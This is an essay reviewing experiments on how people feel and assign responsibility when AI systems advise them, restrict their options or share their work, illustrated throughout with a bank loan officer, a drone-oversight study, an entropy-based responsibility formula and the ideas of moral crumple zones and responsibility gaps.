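A loan officer who confirms a refusal can tell herself that the system made the decision, but she may not believe it. In most experiments on this question, people felt less responsible or less in control when a machine advised them, shared their task or left them only one thing to do. The main exception is a set of experiments in which people took more of the responsibility for a mistake when their teammate was an AI system than when it was a person.

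### Overseers with one option

*Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) came closest to the loan officer's situation. Participants oversaw a simulated drone that delivered packages by itself. In each of ten rounds, they watched a video from the drone's camera, and after 30 seconds a sound warned them of a critical situation such as bad weather. Ten seconds later, the video stopped and six actions appeared. Participants had seven seconds to choose one or reject them all.

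One group could choose any of the six actions. For the other groups, an AI system greyed out the actions it classed as unsafe and left four, two or one, depending on the group. The system was a simulation that made no mistakes, so it always left the right action available in the first nine rounds. In the tenth round, every action led to a crash, so everyone had at least one crash to judge. The 274 people in the analysis then said how much they agreed with statements such as "I was responsible for the crash of the drone".

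People with only one available action felt less responsible than people in each of the other groups, who had two, four or six. Those three groups did not differ reliably from one another. A rough calculation from the paper's test statistics suggests that the number of options explains about 36 per cent of the variation in the ranked ratings of responsibility, which is a large effect. People with one option were also less inclined to think they had caused the crash, and felt they knew less about it.

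The finding that people felt as responsible with two options as with six is less secure. Faas and colleagues chose their sample size to detect medium-sized differences, and with about 68 people in each group, they could easily have missed a small drop with two options.

According to the paper's abstract, the restriction did not change how responsible people thought the AI system was, but the results section gives a significant difference between the groups with one and six options. By the same rough calculation, the number of options explains only about 4 per cent of the variation in these ratings. People's ratings of the system therefore changed little, if at all, compared with their ratings of themselves. Their ratings of the system's developer did not differ reliably between groups.

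So people with one option felt much less responsible, but they did not clearly hold anyone else correspondingly more responsible. They may have blamed the company that ran the drone, which the questionnaire did not ask about, or they may have thought that nobody was responsible. The second possibility should worry employers, because people have no personal reason to prevent a mistake they don't feel responsible for.

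### Choices that only look like choices

People who could choose between actions in the last round had only a pseudo-choice, because no action could have prevented the crash. They still felt more responsible than people who had only one action available, so this comparison comes close to isolating the effect of perceived influence.

The result is compatible with Klusowski and colleagues' finding that choosing a lottery number does not make people overestimate their chances. Their participants mostly knew that every number was equally good, whereas the drone overseers had good reason to think they could have saved the drone. The overseers had just been through nine rounds in which the choice of action mattered, and some of the actions in the last round looked plausible.

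Part of the difference in felt responsibility could also reflect real mistakes. People with one option can hardly have crashed before the last round, because the only action they could choose was the right one. People with more options made more mistakes. The statement about "the crash of the drone" did not specify which crash, so some people with more options may have been thinking of an earlier one that was their fault. Others may have inferred from their earlier crashes that they were bad at the job and had probably caused the last one too.

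Faas and colleagues call the option of rejecting every action a "pseudo-choice". Doing nothing could not resolve a critical situation, and people rarely chose it. The researchers report 50 refusals in about 2,800 decisions in the results section, but 44 in the discussion. The one-option group made 22 of the 50 refusals, more than any other group.

People in the one-option group technically had two choices, since they could take the available action or reject it, but they felt less responsible than people who had two actions to choose from. A second option apparently does little to make people feel responsible if they can see that choosing it will not help. Suppose the loan officer's screen offers "confirm refusal" and "return to queue", and the system refuses every returned application again the next morning. She may take the second button seriously in her first week, but she probably won't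 by her second month.

Faas and colleagues recognize that designers could misuse their results. If two options make people feel as responsible as six, a company might give its staff a meaningless choice so that they keep feeling responsible for what the system does. The researchers argue that such oversight is neither effective nor morally responsible, and that it should not satisfy legal requirements such as those in the European Union's AI Act. They would say the same of a system that offers one suitable action and one unsuitable one, since the overseer then has no meaningful decision to make.

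The AI system in this experiment removed only bad options, but real systems will sometimes remove good ones. A bank's software might offer the officer two loan amounts and hide a third, which is the right one. She might well feel responsible for her choice, even though she could not have made the right decision.

Restricting people's options made their decisions more accurate only when it left them a single action. Cutting six actions to four or two brought no reliable improvement, which surprised the researchers. The only restriction that made the drone safer also removed the need for human judgement. Faas and colleagues question whether the law should require a human overseer in such cases. An overseer who can only confirm the system's choice will pass on any errors it makes, and if it makes none, it is hard to see what the overseer adds.

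### People who give the instructions

The drone overseers responded to what a machine had left them, but people also tell AI what to do and let it carry out the task. In the game built by Didion and colleagues, players judged that they had caused a character's movement when they had picked its direction, but their time estimates showed no sign of an immediate feeling of agency over it.

That game was the second of two experiments. The first, with 35 people in the analysis, adapted an earlier study in which one person's key press prompted another person to act. Didion and colleagues replaced the second person with a computer. The participant pressed a key and heard a beep, the computer spoke a direction, and a square on the screen moved that way. Participants underestimated the delay before the beep, judged the delay before the computer spoke about right, and overestimated the delay before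 the square moved.

In the game, Didion and colleagues removed the beep, so the computer responded directly to the key press. Players now underestimated the delay before the computer spoke, but still did not underestimate the delay before the character moved. If these errors reflect agency, the immediate feeling of agency extends to the computer's response but not to the result. This interpretation is uncertain because neither the game nor the first experiment had a condition in which people only watched.

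The judgements are easier to interpret, but only one of the two experiments, the game, asked people whether they had caused the result. Players who could pick the direction chose to win points 99 per cent of the time, and the researchers dropped the few losing choices from the analysis. The experiment therefore doesn't show how people judge a bad result that followed from their own specific instruction, which is what a loan officer would have to answer for. In Jaquiery and El Zein's voting experiment, people felt more responsible for a reward than for getting nothing, so the judgement might be weaker after a loss.

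### A partner that could step in

*Working with an Online Artificial Partner* (Le, Burke and Bayliss, 2026) examines a situation in which a person and a machine can both act, and it is not clear in advance which of them will. Participants watched a circle grow on a screen and pressed a key to stop it. They lost fewer points the later they stopped it, but lost the most if nobody stopped it before it turned red. They worked alone in some blocks and in others with "Bobby", a virtual partner that could also stop the circle. Bobby was a simple program set to act in 30 per cent of the rounds.

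After each round, participants rated their control over the outcome on a scale up to 100. They also estimated the time between a tone and the circle's change of colour by holding down a key for that long, a measure of intentional binding. In a second experiment, the researchers added blocks in which Bobby watched but could not act.

| What the participant did | Rated control, first experiment | Rated control, second experiment |
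|---|---|---|
| Worked alone | 69 | 72 |
| Worked while Bobby watched | not tested | 70 |
| Worked with Bobby able to act | 63 | 62 |

The analysis included only rounds in which the participant acted, so people felt less in control even of results they had produced themselves, because a partner might have stepped in first. Having Bobby watch made no reliable difference, so company alone does not explain the drop in felt control. Drawing on earlier work with human partners, Le and colleagues suggest that people who could leave the task to someone else have to think about what that person will do. This would make it harder to decide whether to act, and people would feel less in control when they did. A loan officer who knows that a second system will screen her approvals may be in the same position.

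Binding moved in the opposite direction from the ratings. In the first experiment, people reproduced the delay as 98 per cent of its true length when they worked alone and 91 per cent when Bobby could act. In the second, the figures were 89 and 84 per cent. If binding measured agency, these results would mean that people had more agency with a partner, even though they reported less. Le and colleagues suggest that the ratings reflect how people consciously assign responsibility, while binding reflects how strongly they link an action with its effect. The paper's own statistics provide weak evidence for the difference in binding.

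The falls of 5 and 10 points in rated control are modest, and they concern control over a circle. Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility*, asked military cadets about responsibility directly, in a task with much higher imagined stakes. The cadets played drone operators who decided whether to attack, given the presence of enemies and the risk of collateral damage. They did this without AI support, with an aggressive AI system and with a conservative one. They reported less responsibility with either system than without AI, and in the morally difficult cases the systems' advice influenced their decisions.

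The conservative system had this effect too, which suggests that advice can reduce felt responsibility whether it is aggressive or cautious. Cautious advice would not give cadets an excuse for killing bystanders. It could still excuse them for letting an enemy escape, however, so the result does not rule out excuse-making. A bank should not assume that a system which errs towards approving loans will leave its officers feeling fully responsible.

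The results for implicit agency and reported responsibility again differed. The measure of implicit agency rose in the morally difficult situations, while reported responsibility fell when the cadets had AI support.

The cadets did not choose whether to have an AI system. People who can choose may use one because they think it will take some of the responsibility. *Strategic delegation of moral decisions to AI* reports an experiment in which people decided how much money to transfer to a recipient and could involve an AI system in the decision. Those who involved it gave significantly less. They also tended to attribute more responsibility to the AI system. This correlation could arise because people who believe an AI system can share responsibility are more likely to involve one, or because people who have used one to keep more money then want to believe that it shares responsibility.

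People with a stronger concern for others were more likely to involve the AI system than people who mainly looked after themselves. This would make sense if involving the system relieves guilt, since people who feel no guilt don't need the relief. A conscientious loan officer might therefore be more tempted to rely on a recommendation than a colleague who wouldn't feel guilty about the decision.

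### More responsible with AI than with a colleague

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports a result that seems to contradict all this. In the first experiment, 302 people imagined processing loan applications with one teammate, either an AI system or a human colleague. They then read that customers had complained of discrimination and that an internal audit had found their team responsible. Nothing in the story showed which of the two had made the mistake.

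Participants rated their responsibility on a slider from 0 ("I am not responsible") to 100 ("I am responsible"). The average was 48 with an AI teammate and 41 with a human one. In a later experiment, where the team had lent people more than they could repay, the averages were 59 and 48. In another, which was again about discrimination, they were 56 and 45. Participants who judged another employee instead of themselves also gave higher ratings when that employee's teammate was an AI.

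These three separate samples include about 900 people in total, and the difference is the opposite of what we would expect if people were protecting themselves. An AI system is easy to blame and can't object, so people looking for an excuse would have taken less responsibility when they had an AI teammate.

Nyilasy and colleagues argue that autonomy explains the result. People see an AI system as working within limits set by others, so they think the person working with it had more freedom to question or change the decision. In one experiment, participants rated the person as more autonomous, relative to the teammate, when the teammate was an AI system. Statistically, this accounted for a little under half of the effect on responsibility. But these participants were judging an employee in a story. The researchers did not measure autonomy in any of the experiments where people judged themselves,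 so the explanation is untested for felt responsibility.

They tested two rival explanations. One was that people take responsibility because working with AI threatens their sense of their own worth, but participants with an AI teammate felt no more threatened than the others. The other was that people hold a machine less responsible because they think it has less of a mind. Participants did think a machine has less of a mind, but this did not explain how they divided the responsibility.

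Participants risked nothing by admitting responsibility on a slider, while a real loan officer facing an audit could lose her job. The researchers also did not register their plans in advance. The main problem, though, is that participants in the later experiments divided responsibility between themselves and their teammate, so assigning more to one meant assigning less to the other.

A person's share of responsibility can rise without her feeling more responsible. Suppose a loan officer rates her own responsibility for a mistake at 40 out of 100. If she rates her human colleague's at 60, her share of the total is 40 per cent. If she works with an AI system instead and rates its responsibility at 20, her share is 67 per cent, although her own rating is still 40. The slider in the first experiment had labels that referred only to the participant, so it may have come closer to measuring how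 responsible people felt. The difference was also smallest in that experiment, at 7 points compared with more than 10 in the later ones.

People in the first experiment also differed a good deal from the averages. The standard deviation, a measure of how widely answers spread, was 24 with a human teammate and 33 with an AI one. It would have been about 29 if answers had been spread evenly along the slider. Because 33 is higher than that, many people with an AI teammate must have taken either nearly all the responsibility or hardly any. A bank that relied on the average would therefore misjudge much of its staff.

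### Does the comparison explain the contradiction?

The experiments did not compare working with AI to the same thing.

| Experiment | Situation with AI | Compared with | People's ratings of themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salatino and colleagues | Advice from an aggressive or conservative system | No AI support | Less responsible |
| Le and colleagues | Virtual partner able to act | Working alone | Less in control |
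| Faas and colleagues | System leaves one action | System leaves two, four or six | Less responsible |
| Nyilasy and colleagues | AI teammate | Human teammate | Larger share of responsibility |

The four results could all be true if people feel most responsible when they act alone, less responsible with an AI system and least responsible with another person. A colleague can take responsibility in a way that a machine can't, since she can apologise, explain herself and lose her job. On this view, the loan officer would feel less responsible working with the bank's software than she did alone, but more responsible than she would with a human partner.

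There is good evidence that working with a human partner also makes people feel less in control than working alone. Le and colleagues modelled their task on experiments by Beyer and colleagues, in which people stopped a rolling ball alone or with a partner in the next room. People rated their control lower when they had a partner.

There is much weaker evidence that a machine lowers these ratings less than a person does. Ciardo and colleagues ran a similar task with a robot, and Le and colleagues describe the results as comparable to those with a human partner. The effect did not occur with a mechanical pump, so it may depend on people seeing the machine as acting on purpose. Contrary to the proposed order, a review by Wen and Imamizu, also cited by Le and colleagues, found that people who share control with a machine often have a weaker sense of agency than people who cooperate with each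 other.

Those findings are about control, but Nyilasy and colleagues asked about responsibility. A loan officer may feel she has little control over a system she doesn't understand and still think she must answer for its mistakes because the system can't. If so, working with AI could leave people feeling less in control but more responsible than working with a colleague would.

The studies made different comparisons, so their results don't contradict each other, but this doesn't show that the proposed order is right. Researchers could test the order by having people make the same loan decisions alone, with a colleague and with an AI system, and rate the responsibility of everyone involved on separate scales. Until then, employers have stronger evidence that AI advice makes people feel less responsible than when they decide alone, and weaker evidence that it makes them feel more responsible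 than when they work with a colleague. This is because the cadets made decisions before rating themselves, while the people with AI teammates only imagined having made them.

### How much of the work people put in

Researchers have also used experiments on AI-assisted writing to test whether people feel that the result is theirs. The theory of psychological ownership predicts that people feel this more strongly when they put more of themselves into the work.

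In *Writing with AI Lowers Psychological Ownership, but Longer Prompts Can Help* (2025), Nikhita Joshi and Daniel Vogel had people write either a short story or a prompt that an AI system turned into one. People felt more ownership of the story when they had to write a longer prompt, and their comments suggest that they had thought more about the plot. The benefit levelled off once the prompt was about three-quarters as long as the story, by which point they had done much of the writing.

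AI help that does more of the work can improve people's writing, but it seems to weaken their feeling that the text is their own. In *Shaping Human-AI Collaboration* (2024), Paramveer Dhillon and colleagues had 131 people write short arguments without AI, with AI suggestions for the next sentence, and with AI suggestions for the next paragraph. Suggesting whole paragraphs improved the quality and speed of the writing, while suggesting sentences did not reliably improve either. Using the AI also moderately reduced people's feeling that the text was their own.

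An employer can't fix this just by giving staff more choices. In *Shaping AI's Beliefs Before It Generates*, Wang and Pushkarna (2026) describe a tool they built at Google DeepMind. Before the AI system produces an image, story or video, the tool shows users what the system has assumed about their request and lets them correct it. It also asks them questions with several possible answers. Eight people tried it and rated its effect on a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 meant no change.

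The eight participants rated their sense of agency with the tool at 4.1 on average and their control at 3.9, but ownership at only 3.2 and authorship, meaning their willingness to take public credit, at 2.8. One participant said they felt no ownership of the final product because the tool had offered them options at every step. The participants were all colleagues of the tool's makers and there was no comparison group, so the study can't establish much. But the comment fits the theory, because someone who picks from a machine's list has some control over the work without having put many of their own ideas into it.

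At the bank, the officer might choose a reason for refusal from the AI system's list, or write two sentences of her own before she sees the system's reasons. The writing experiments suggest that she would be more likely to regard the assessment as hers if she wrote it herself. We can't infer from this that she would also feel more responsible if it turned out to be wrong, because the experiments involved short stories, and a wrong refusal can lose someone a flat.

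People also put their names to work that they don't feel is theirs. In *The AI Ghostwriter Effect* (2024), Fiona Draxler and colleagues found that people did not see themselves as the owners of text an AI system had written for them, but tended not to credit the system in public. They felt more ownership when they had more influence over the text.

Hong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Owning what one did not make*, illustrate this gap with a manager who approves an email that a secretary drafted. The secretary wrote it and may feel it is hers, but the manager is responsible for sending it. An officer who approves a refusal that the AI system drafted is in the manager's position, and the bank can ask her to explain it even if little of it feels like her own work.

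## How much of an AI-assisted decision is the person's own, and does blame follow?

When an officer signs a refusal that an AI system drafted, her signature doesn't show how much she shaped it. In *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, Douer and Meyer (2018) proposed a formula for how much a person contributes to such decisions. They call the result causal responsibility. Their main concern was weapons that choose targets automatically, because governments had promised to keep a person involved without saying how much that person should contribute.

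### A formula for a person's share

The formula uses entropy, a measure of how hard something is to predict. If an officer refuses half of all applications and an observer knows nothing else about her, predicting her next decision is like predicting a coin toss, and the entropy is 1 bit. If she refuses 90 per cent, the observer can guess "refusal" and usually be right, so the entropy falls to 0.47 bits. If she refuses everybody, the observer will always be right, and the entropy is zero.

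Let X be the officer's decision and Y the system's recommendation. H(X) is the entropy of her decisions, and H(X|Y) is the entropy that remains once the observer has seen what the system recommended. Her share is

H(X|Y) ÷ H(X)

Her share ranges from 0, when knowing the recommendation is always enough to predict what she will do and no entropy remains, to 1, when knowing it doesn't help at all and all the entropy remains.

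A bank could calculate this from its records, because H(X|Y) equals H(X,Y) minus H(Y), where H(X,Y) is the entropy of the two decisions taken as a pair. (Two later papers on the formula misprint this step and subtract H(X).) Suppose that the system recommends refusing half of all applications, and that the officer follows it 90 per cent of the time, whether it recommends refusal or approval. Out of 100 applications, they both refuse 45, both approve 45, and disagree on 10, 5 in each direction. H(X,Y) is then 1.47 and H(Y), the entropy of the system's recommendations, is 1, so H(X|Y) is 0.47. The officer also refuses half the applications, so H(X) is 1 and her share is 0.47. If she follows the system 99 per cent of the time, her share falls to 0.08.

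Her share is 0.47 even though she changed the result in only 10 per cent of the files. The formula gives these few disagreements a lot of weight because an observer who has seen the recommendation can't predict when they will occur.

Douer and Meyer also calculated the share for an ideal operator, who knows exactly how reliable she and the system are and combines the two judgements in the best possible way. In their weapon example, her share fell below 20 per cent when the system was more than twice as good as she was at telling targets from other objects, and was close to zero when it was three times as good. The results were the same whether she had to authorise each attack or could only stop it. They conclude that requiring a person "in the loop" does not ensure that the person matters, and that people contribute much only when they can add something the system lacks, such as information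 of their own.

### Taking too large a share

*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) compared the formula's predictions for an ideal operator with the behaviour of 60 students, most of them from an engineering faculty. The students played quality inspectors in a factory. Each item appeared as a rectangle, and defective items tended to be taller than intact ones. A red or green light showed how an automatic system had classified the item, and the student then accepted or rejected it. Students lost twice as many points for accepting a defective item as for rejecting an intact one.

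The heights of defective and intact items overlapped, and the researchers made the task harder for half the students by increasing the overlap. They described ability by sensitivity, the distance between the average heights of defective and intact items, in standard deviations. The weak students had a sensitivity of 1 and the strong students 2.3. Every student worked with both a weak system, which had a sensitivity of 1 and classified 69 per cent of items correctly, and a strong one, which had a sensitivity of 2.3 and classified 87 per cent correctly.

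| Student | System | Share for an ideal operator | Actual share | Rating of own contribution, from 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Weak | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Weak | Strong | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| Strong | Weak | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| Strong | Strong | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |

The prediction was accurate except when people who judged the rectangles poorly had a strong system. They should have left almost everything to the light, but they relied too much on their own judgement, and their share of the decision was 46 per cent instead of 12. With the system they reached a sensitivity of 2.0, lower than the 2.3 the system reached alone, so they would have made better decisions by ignoring the rectangles and copying the light.

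This complicates Douer and Meyer's proposal to use the formula to measure whether human control over a system is meaningful. The weak judges had almost four times the share of an ideal operator because they overruled a system that was usually right. A regulator who asked banks to show that their officers had a large share would be rewarding this mistake.

In a second experiment, 30 students, all weak judges, used two strong systems. One was balanced, like the strong system in the first experiment. The other almost never let a defective item through, but it showed a red light for about 80 per cent of items, and only about half of those were defective. The students' share was 43 per cent with the balanced system, which repeats the earlier result, and 85 per cent with the cautious one. An ideal operator's share would have been 12 per cent with the balanced system and 73 per cent with the cautious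 one. People therefore have more to contribute when a system is set to different priorities from theirs, even if it is much better at the task. If a bank's system refuses anyone with the slightest risk of default, an officer who also cares about wrongful refusals will have many decisions to correct.

The students had a fairly good idea of how much they had contributed. Across the six combinations of student and system in the two experiments, their average ratings of their own contribution had a correlation of 0.94 with their actual share. But the ratings depended more on how good the students thought the system was than on what they had done with it.

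Douer and Meyer call these ratings subjective responsibility, but the questions were about how much the students had relied on the system and whether they could have done as well without it, so they did not measure felt responsibility. Only one question used the word "responsible", asking whether a person aided by the system remained responsible for the classification. Weak judges who used the strong system averaged 4.3 out of 7 on this question, although they rated their own contribution at 2.5. The two questions are too different to compare the scores directly, but the answers suggest that students did not think a small contribution removed responsibility.

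### The dairy

*Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) is a small study of responsibility in an Israeli cheese factory. When a sensor reports that a milk tank is empty, the control-room operator is supposed to press a button that flushes the tank with detergent. About once a month, one of the 30 sensors fails and reports that a tank is empty when it still holds milk. If the operator presses the button then, he ruins the milk.

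The operator could leave the control room, climb the tank and look inside, but this takes 15 minutes and costs the factory 750 shekels in lost production. Flushing a tank that still holds milk costs 5,040 shekels on average. However, 99.975 per cent of the alerts are correct, and even when the operator suspects a false alarm, there is only about a 0.2 per cent chance that he is right. Flushing then has an expected cost of about 11 shekels, compared with about 750 for looking. An ideal operator would therefore always act on the alert, so the formula gives him a share of zero. The researchers calculated this figure and did not observe how often real operators went to look.

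They then described three incidents to five people at the factory. In the first, the operator obeyed a false alert and ruined 2,000 litres of milk. A control-room operator thought his colleague had acted more or less correctly and bore little responsibility. The shift supervisor, the quality manager, the finance chief and a production worker all thought he had acted wrongly and was largely or fully responsible.

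In the story, the supervisor had filled the tank half an hour earlier, and a full tank normally lasts about four hours. That made the alert much more suspicious than the average one, and the operator could have learned this by calling the supervisor. The real supervisor held the operator responsible for this reason. Douer and colleagues see the managers as outsiders blaming a man who contributed nothing. But the calculation left out the call, which would have taken almost no effort, so the managers may have had a better case than one would conclude based on the formula alone.

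Holding the operator responsible is harder to defend in the third incident. He suspected a false alert, went to look and found the tank empty. Most of the five thought he had acted correctly, but the supervisor, the finance chief and the production worker still held him responsible for the 15-minute delay. If this is typical, an operator can be held responsible for the loss whether he trusts the sensor or checks it. But five people are too few to establish a pattern, and the researchers call the answers anecdotal.

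The same paper misreports the earlier laboratory study as finding that people held others more responsible than themselves. The laboratory study reports that people rated themselves and others similarly, so it can't support the pattern at the dairy.

### What the formula leaves out

An officer who ignores the file and tosses a coin has a share of 1, the highest possible, because knowing the system's recommendation doesn't help predict her decision. If she instead always does the opposite of what the system recommends, her decision is perfectly predictable from the recommendation, so her share is 0. An officer who always follows the system also has a share of 0, even though the first officer has reversed every result.

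The share does not reflect diligence either. Suppose the system makes 10 mistakes in 1,000 files, five wrongful refusals and five wrongful approvals. One officer reads every file, corrects all 10 mistakes and agrees with the other 990 recommendations. Her share is 0.08 because she has followed the system 99 per cent of the time. Her colleague reads nothing, reverses 100 recommendations at random and has a share of 0.47. On average, the colleague corrects one of the system's mistakes and adds 99 new ones, which leaves the bank with 108 wrong decisions instead of the system's 10.

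If the system made no mistakes for a year, the careful officer would agree with every recommendation and her share would be zero, the same as that of a colleague who would have confirmed anything. The careful officer would have used her veto if needed, but the formula counts only disagreements that happen.

These points limit how the number should be used, and Douer and Meyer accept some of them. They intend it for designers who want to know how much a person will contribute on average, and say it can't determine how far someone caused a particular outcome. The bank could reasonably use it to find out whether its officers ever depart from the system, then read the disputed files to see whether they were right to do so.

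They also describe a measure for single past events, which psychologists have used in experiments. It gives a person a responsibility of 1 ÷ (N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other things that would have had to be different for her action to decide the outcome. Suppose a committee of three votes unanimously to refuse a loan. No member could have changed the result alone, but if one of the others had voted to approve, each remaining vote for refusal would have been decisive. N is therefore 1, and each member's responsibility is a half. In a committee of five, N is 2 and each member's responsibility is a third.

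If the loan officer could have approved the loan just by clicking a different button, nothing else had to change, so N is 0 and her responsibility is 1, even though she never used her veto. The system's responsibility may also be 1, if she would have approved the loan had the system recommended it. The two numbers can add up to more than 1, so the system's responsibility does not reduce hers. But this measure ignores how likely she was to notice the mistake, so Douer and Meyer consider it of limited use for designing systems.

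### Blame when people could not have acted in time

Most people who blame an officer or a driver don't know how much of the decision was that person's own. They hear that something went wrong and that a person was supposed to be watching. In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022) tested whether people make allowances for how hard it is to watch a machine and then take over from it.

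The researchers recruited 250 people with driving licences and analysed the answers of 238. Each read about Robyn, whose car had been driving itself without trouble for a long time when it suddenly asked her to take over. She didn't, and the car crashed. Depending on the version, she had been paying full attention or had been distracted for a few seconds or longer, either because she had chosen to do something else, such as find a podcast, or because her mind had wandered.

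Readers understood that distraction made Robyn less aware of the road and less able to avoid the crash, but they blamed her somewhat more when she was distracted than when she was attentive. They blamed her about as much when her mind had wandered as when she had chosen to look at a screen. They held her mainly responsible in every version. In the researchers' model, the car's responsibility was about 65 points below hers on a 100-point scale, and the manufacturer's was about 56 points below.

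The study could have missed a small reduction in responsibility for drivers who seemed less able to take over, but probably not a large one. At the upper end of the range the researchers consider plausible, a driver who seemed 50 points less able would have received about 12 points less responsibility.

Whether the readers were unfair to Robyn depends on when she should have acted. She could do little in the last second, but she could have left the podcast alone a minute earlier. Many readers argued that she had agreed to supervise the car and had not done it. This is a reasonable objection to a driver who reads the news, but a weaker one to a driver whose mind wanders, because research on people who supervise machines shows that their attention drifts during long, uneventful periods whether they want it to or not. The readers did not learn about this research from the study, and most of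 them had rarely or never driven such a car.

Other experiments, which Beckers and colleagues review, found that people do shift responsibility to the car or its maker when the driver has no steering wheel or other means of taking over. So observers seem to excuse people who have no formal power to intervene, but not people who have that power and can't realistically use it. The bank can easily give an officer a "reject" button, but giving the officer time to read the debt record is expensive. An applicant may blame an officer who has the button and 20 seconds per file as much as one who has an hour.

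### Blame when an AI system gave advice

People hold a driver somewhat less responsible when her car has advised her. In *Intelligence brings responsibility* (Longin, Bahrami and Deroy, 2023), 746 people read about a driver whose car had an AI assistant, which was either on or off and communicated through speech or a vibrating steering wheel. They rated how responsible the driver and the assistant were for a crash, or for avoiding one, on a 200-point scale.

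After a crash, readers rated the driver 28 points less responsible when the assistant was on than when it was off, and the assistant 47 points more responsible. They still held the driver more responsible than the assistant, by 68 points. But when the driver avoided the crash, they gave the assistant about as much credit as the driver, even though they described it as a tool.

Longin and colleagues claim that only AI has this effect, because a follow-up study with 194 people and an ordinary warning system found no significant change. But the driver's responsibility fell by 17 points in that study too, and the range given for the fall excludes zero. The difference between 28 and 17 points could easily be chance. The two studies differ more clearly on the assistants' own responsibility, since readers did not hold the ordinary system more responsible when it was on. The researchers therefore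 have good evidence that people assign responsibility to something called AI, but weaker evidence that this reduces the driver's responsibility more than an ordinary warning system would.

Ratings also cost nothing to give. *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (Leib, Köbis and Soraperra, 2025) reports an experiment in which people could give up some of their own money to punish real decision-makers who had behaved selfishly. Some of the decision-makers had first read advice to be selfish or generous, which came from either an AI system or a person. The others had received no advice.

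Compared with selfish people who had received no advice, evaluators punished selfish people less if the advice had encouraged selfishness, and more if they had ignored advice to be generous. The researchers had expected a human adviser to take more responsibility away from the decision-maker than an AI system would. Evaluators did rate people who followed an AI system's advice as more responsible than people who followed a human's, but whether the advice came from a human or an AI system made no difference to the punishment.

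This resembles Nyilasy and colleagues' finding that people take a larger share of responsibility with an AI teammate than with a human one. It also shows that a higher rating does not always lead to a heavier penalty. If the result carries over to the bank, an officer who confirms a wrongful refusal that the system recommended can expect some leniency, about as much as if a colleague had given her the same advice. If she refuses an applicant whom the system recommended approving, she can expect less leniency than if she had received no advice.

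### Blame when the job itself shrinks

Observers reduced the responsibility they assigned to a person much more when AI took over most of her role. In *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution* (Liu and Li, 2026), 300 adults read about a legal decision that turned out badly because mitigating information received too little weight. Each read one of three versions and rated the responsibility of the human reviewer and the AI system from 1 to 7.

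| What the AI system did | What the reviewer did | Reviewer's responsibility | AI system's responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found and organised documents | Assessed the evidence and made the recommendation | 5.56 | 1.99 |
| Made a recommendation and gave reasons | Could inspect the evidence and revise or reject the recommendation | 4.44 | 3.22 |
| Did most of the analysis | Looked for obvious procedural errors, then confirmed | 3.87 | 4.76 |

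The responsibility readers assigned to the reviewer fell by 1.12 points between the first and second versions and by another 0.57 between the second and third. These are large differences, but their cause is unclear. With each version, the AI system did more, and the reviewer had less authority and fewer chances to step in. Liu and Li acknowledge that readers may have responded to any or all of these changes.

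Readers also thought the reviewer had less control in the later versions, but that can't explain the result, because the stories had just told them how much control she had. The responsibility rating combines blame with legal responsibility, accountability and the duty to prevent mistakes, which people may judge differently. All participants were aged 18 to 35 and lived in one city. The surviving records don't show why the researchers excluded 18 other people, or whether those people had already read a story.

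Even so, readers held the legal reviewer less responsible when her job became smaller, whereas in the driving study they barely adjusted Robyn's responsibility when her job stayed the same but her ability to do it varied. Together with the research on cars without steering wheels, this suggests that observers judge people more by the role they were given than by whether anyone could have performed it. This remains a guess, because no experiment has varied role and ability separately in the same story. A simple experiment could do this with a loan officer, changing her authority in some versions and the time she had for each file in others.

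### Crumple zones and gaps

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where a person who had little control over an automated system takes the blame when it fails, which protects the technology and the company behind it. The term comes from the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. The autopilot switched off when ice blocked the speed sensors, and the pilots, who suddenly had to fly by hand, lost control of the aircraft. Public attention focused on their errors, although years of relying on automation had given them little practice at flying manually.

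The driving study supports the idea that people who supervise a machine can receive more blame than their ability to intervene justifies. So does the uneven way Longin's readers gave the assistant credit and blame. Given the telephone call, the dairy managers don't look like another example.

The evidence suggests that a machine's involvement can reduce the blame on a person, rather than increase it. In Longin's study, a driver received less blame with an active assistant, and in Liu and Li's, a reviewer received less as the AI system did more. In Leib's, selfish decision-makers were punished less when an AI system had encouraged them. People who work with AI may therefore receive less blame than they would have alone, but still too much.

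Whether the person gets too much blame depends on how much control they had, and the studies of cars and courts couldn't measure that because they used invented stories. We also learn little from them about the company that a crumple zone is supposed to protect. Among the observer studies described here, only Beckers and colleagues asked about the manufacturer, and none asked about an employer who chose the system and set the pace of the work. Participants in these studies also rated blame without the pressure present in the accidents Elish wrote about, which led to official inquiries and news coverage, where companies have lawyers and press officers and a single operator may have neither.

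Philosophers have worried more about the opposite problem, in which nobody is a fair target for blame. Andreas Matthias called this the responsibility gap in 2004. He argued that when a machine learns from experience, its makers can't fully predict what it will do and its users can't control it, so neither has enough control to be fairly held responsible for what it does. The Control Principle, applied strictly, leads to the same conclusion.

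In 2021, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci divided the problem into four gaps. First, there may be nobody who deserves blame for a harm. Second, the people involved may be unable to explain a decision to those it affects. Third, public officials may be unable to explain it to citizens. Fourth, the people who build and use a system may not see preventing harm as their job, or may not know how to do it. These gaps can occur separately. For example, a bank that can reconstruct exactly why its software refused an applicant can explain the refusal to her, even if no individual was at fault. Faas and colleagues' drone overseers, who felt less responsible when they had only one option, are closer to the fourth gap.

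Matthias's argument is strongest when nobody could have anticipated the mistake. It is weaker for the refused loan. The bank may not have known that its system would attach this stranger's debt to this file, but it could have expected a system that matches names to debts to make some wrong matches. It could have tested for such errors before using the system and given officers time to look for them. Somebody at the bank decided whether to do these things, and that person had more control over the refusal than the officer who clicked.

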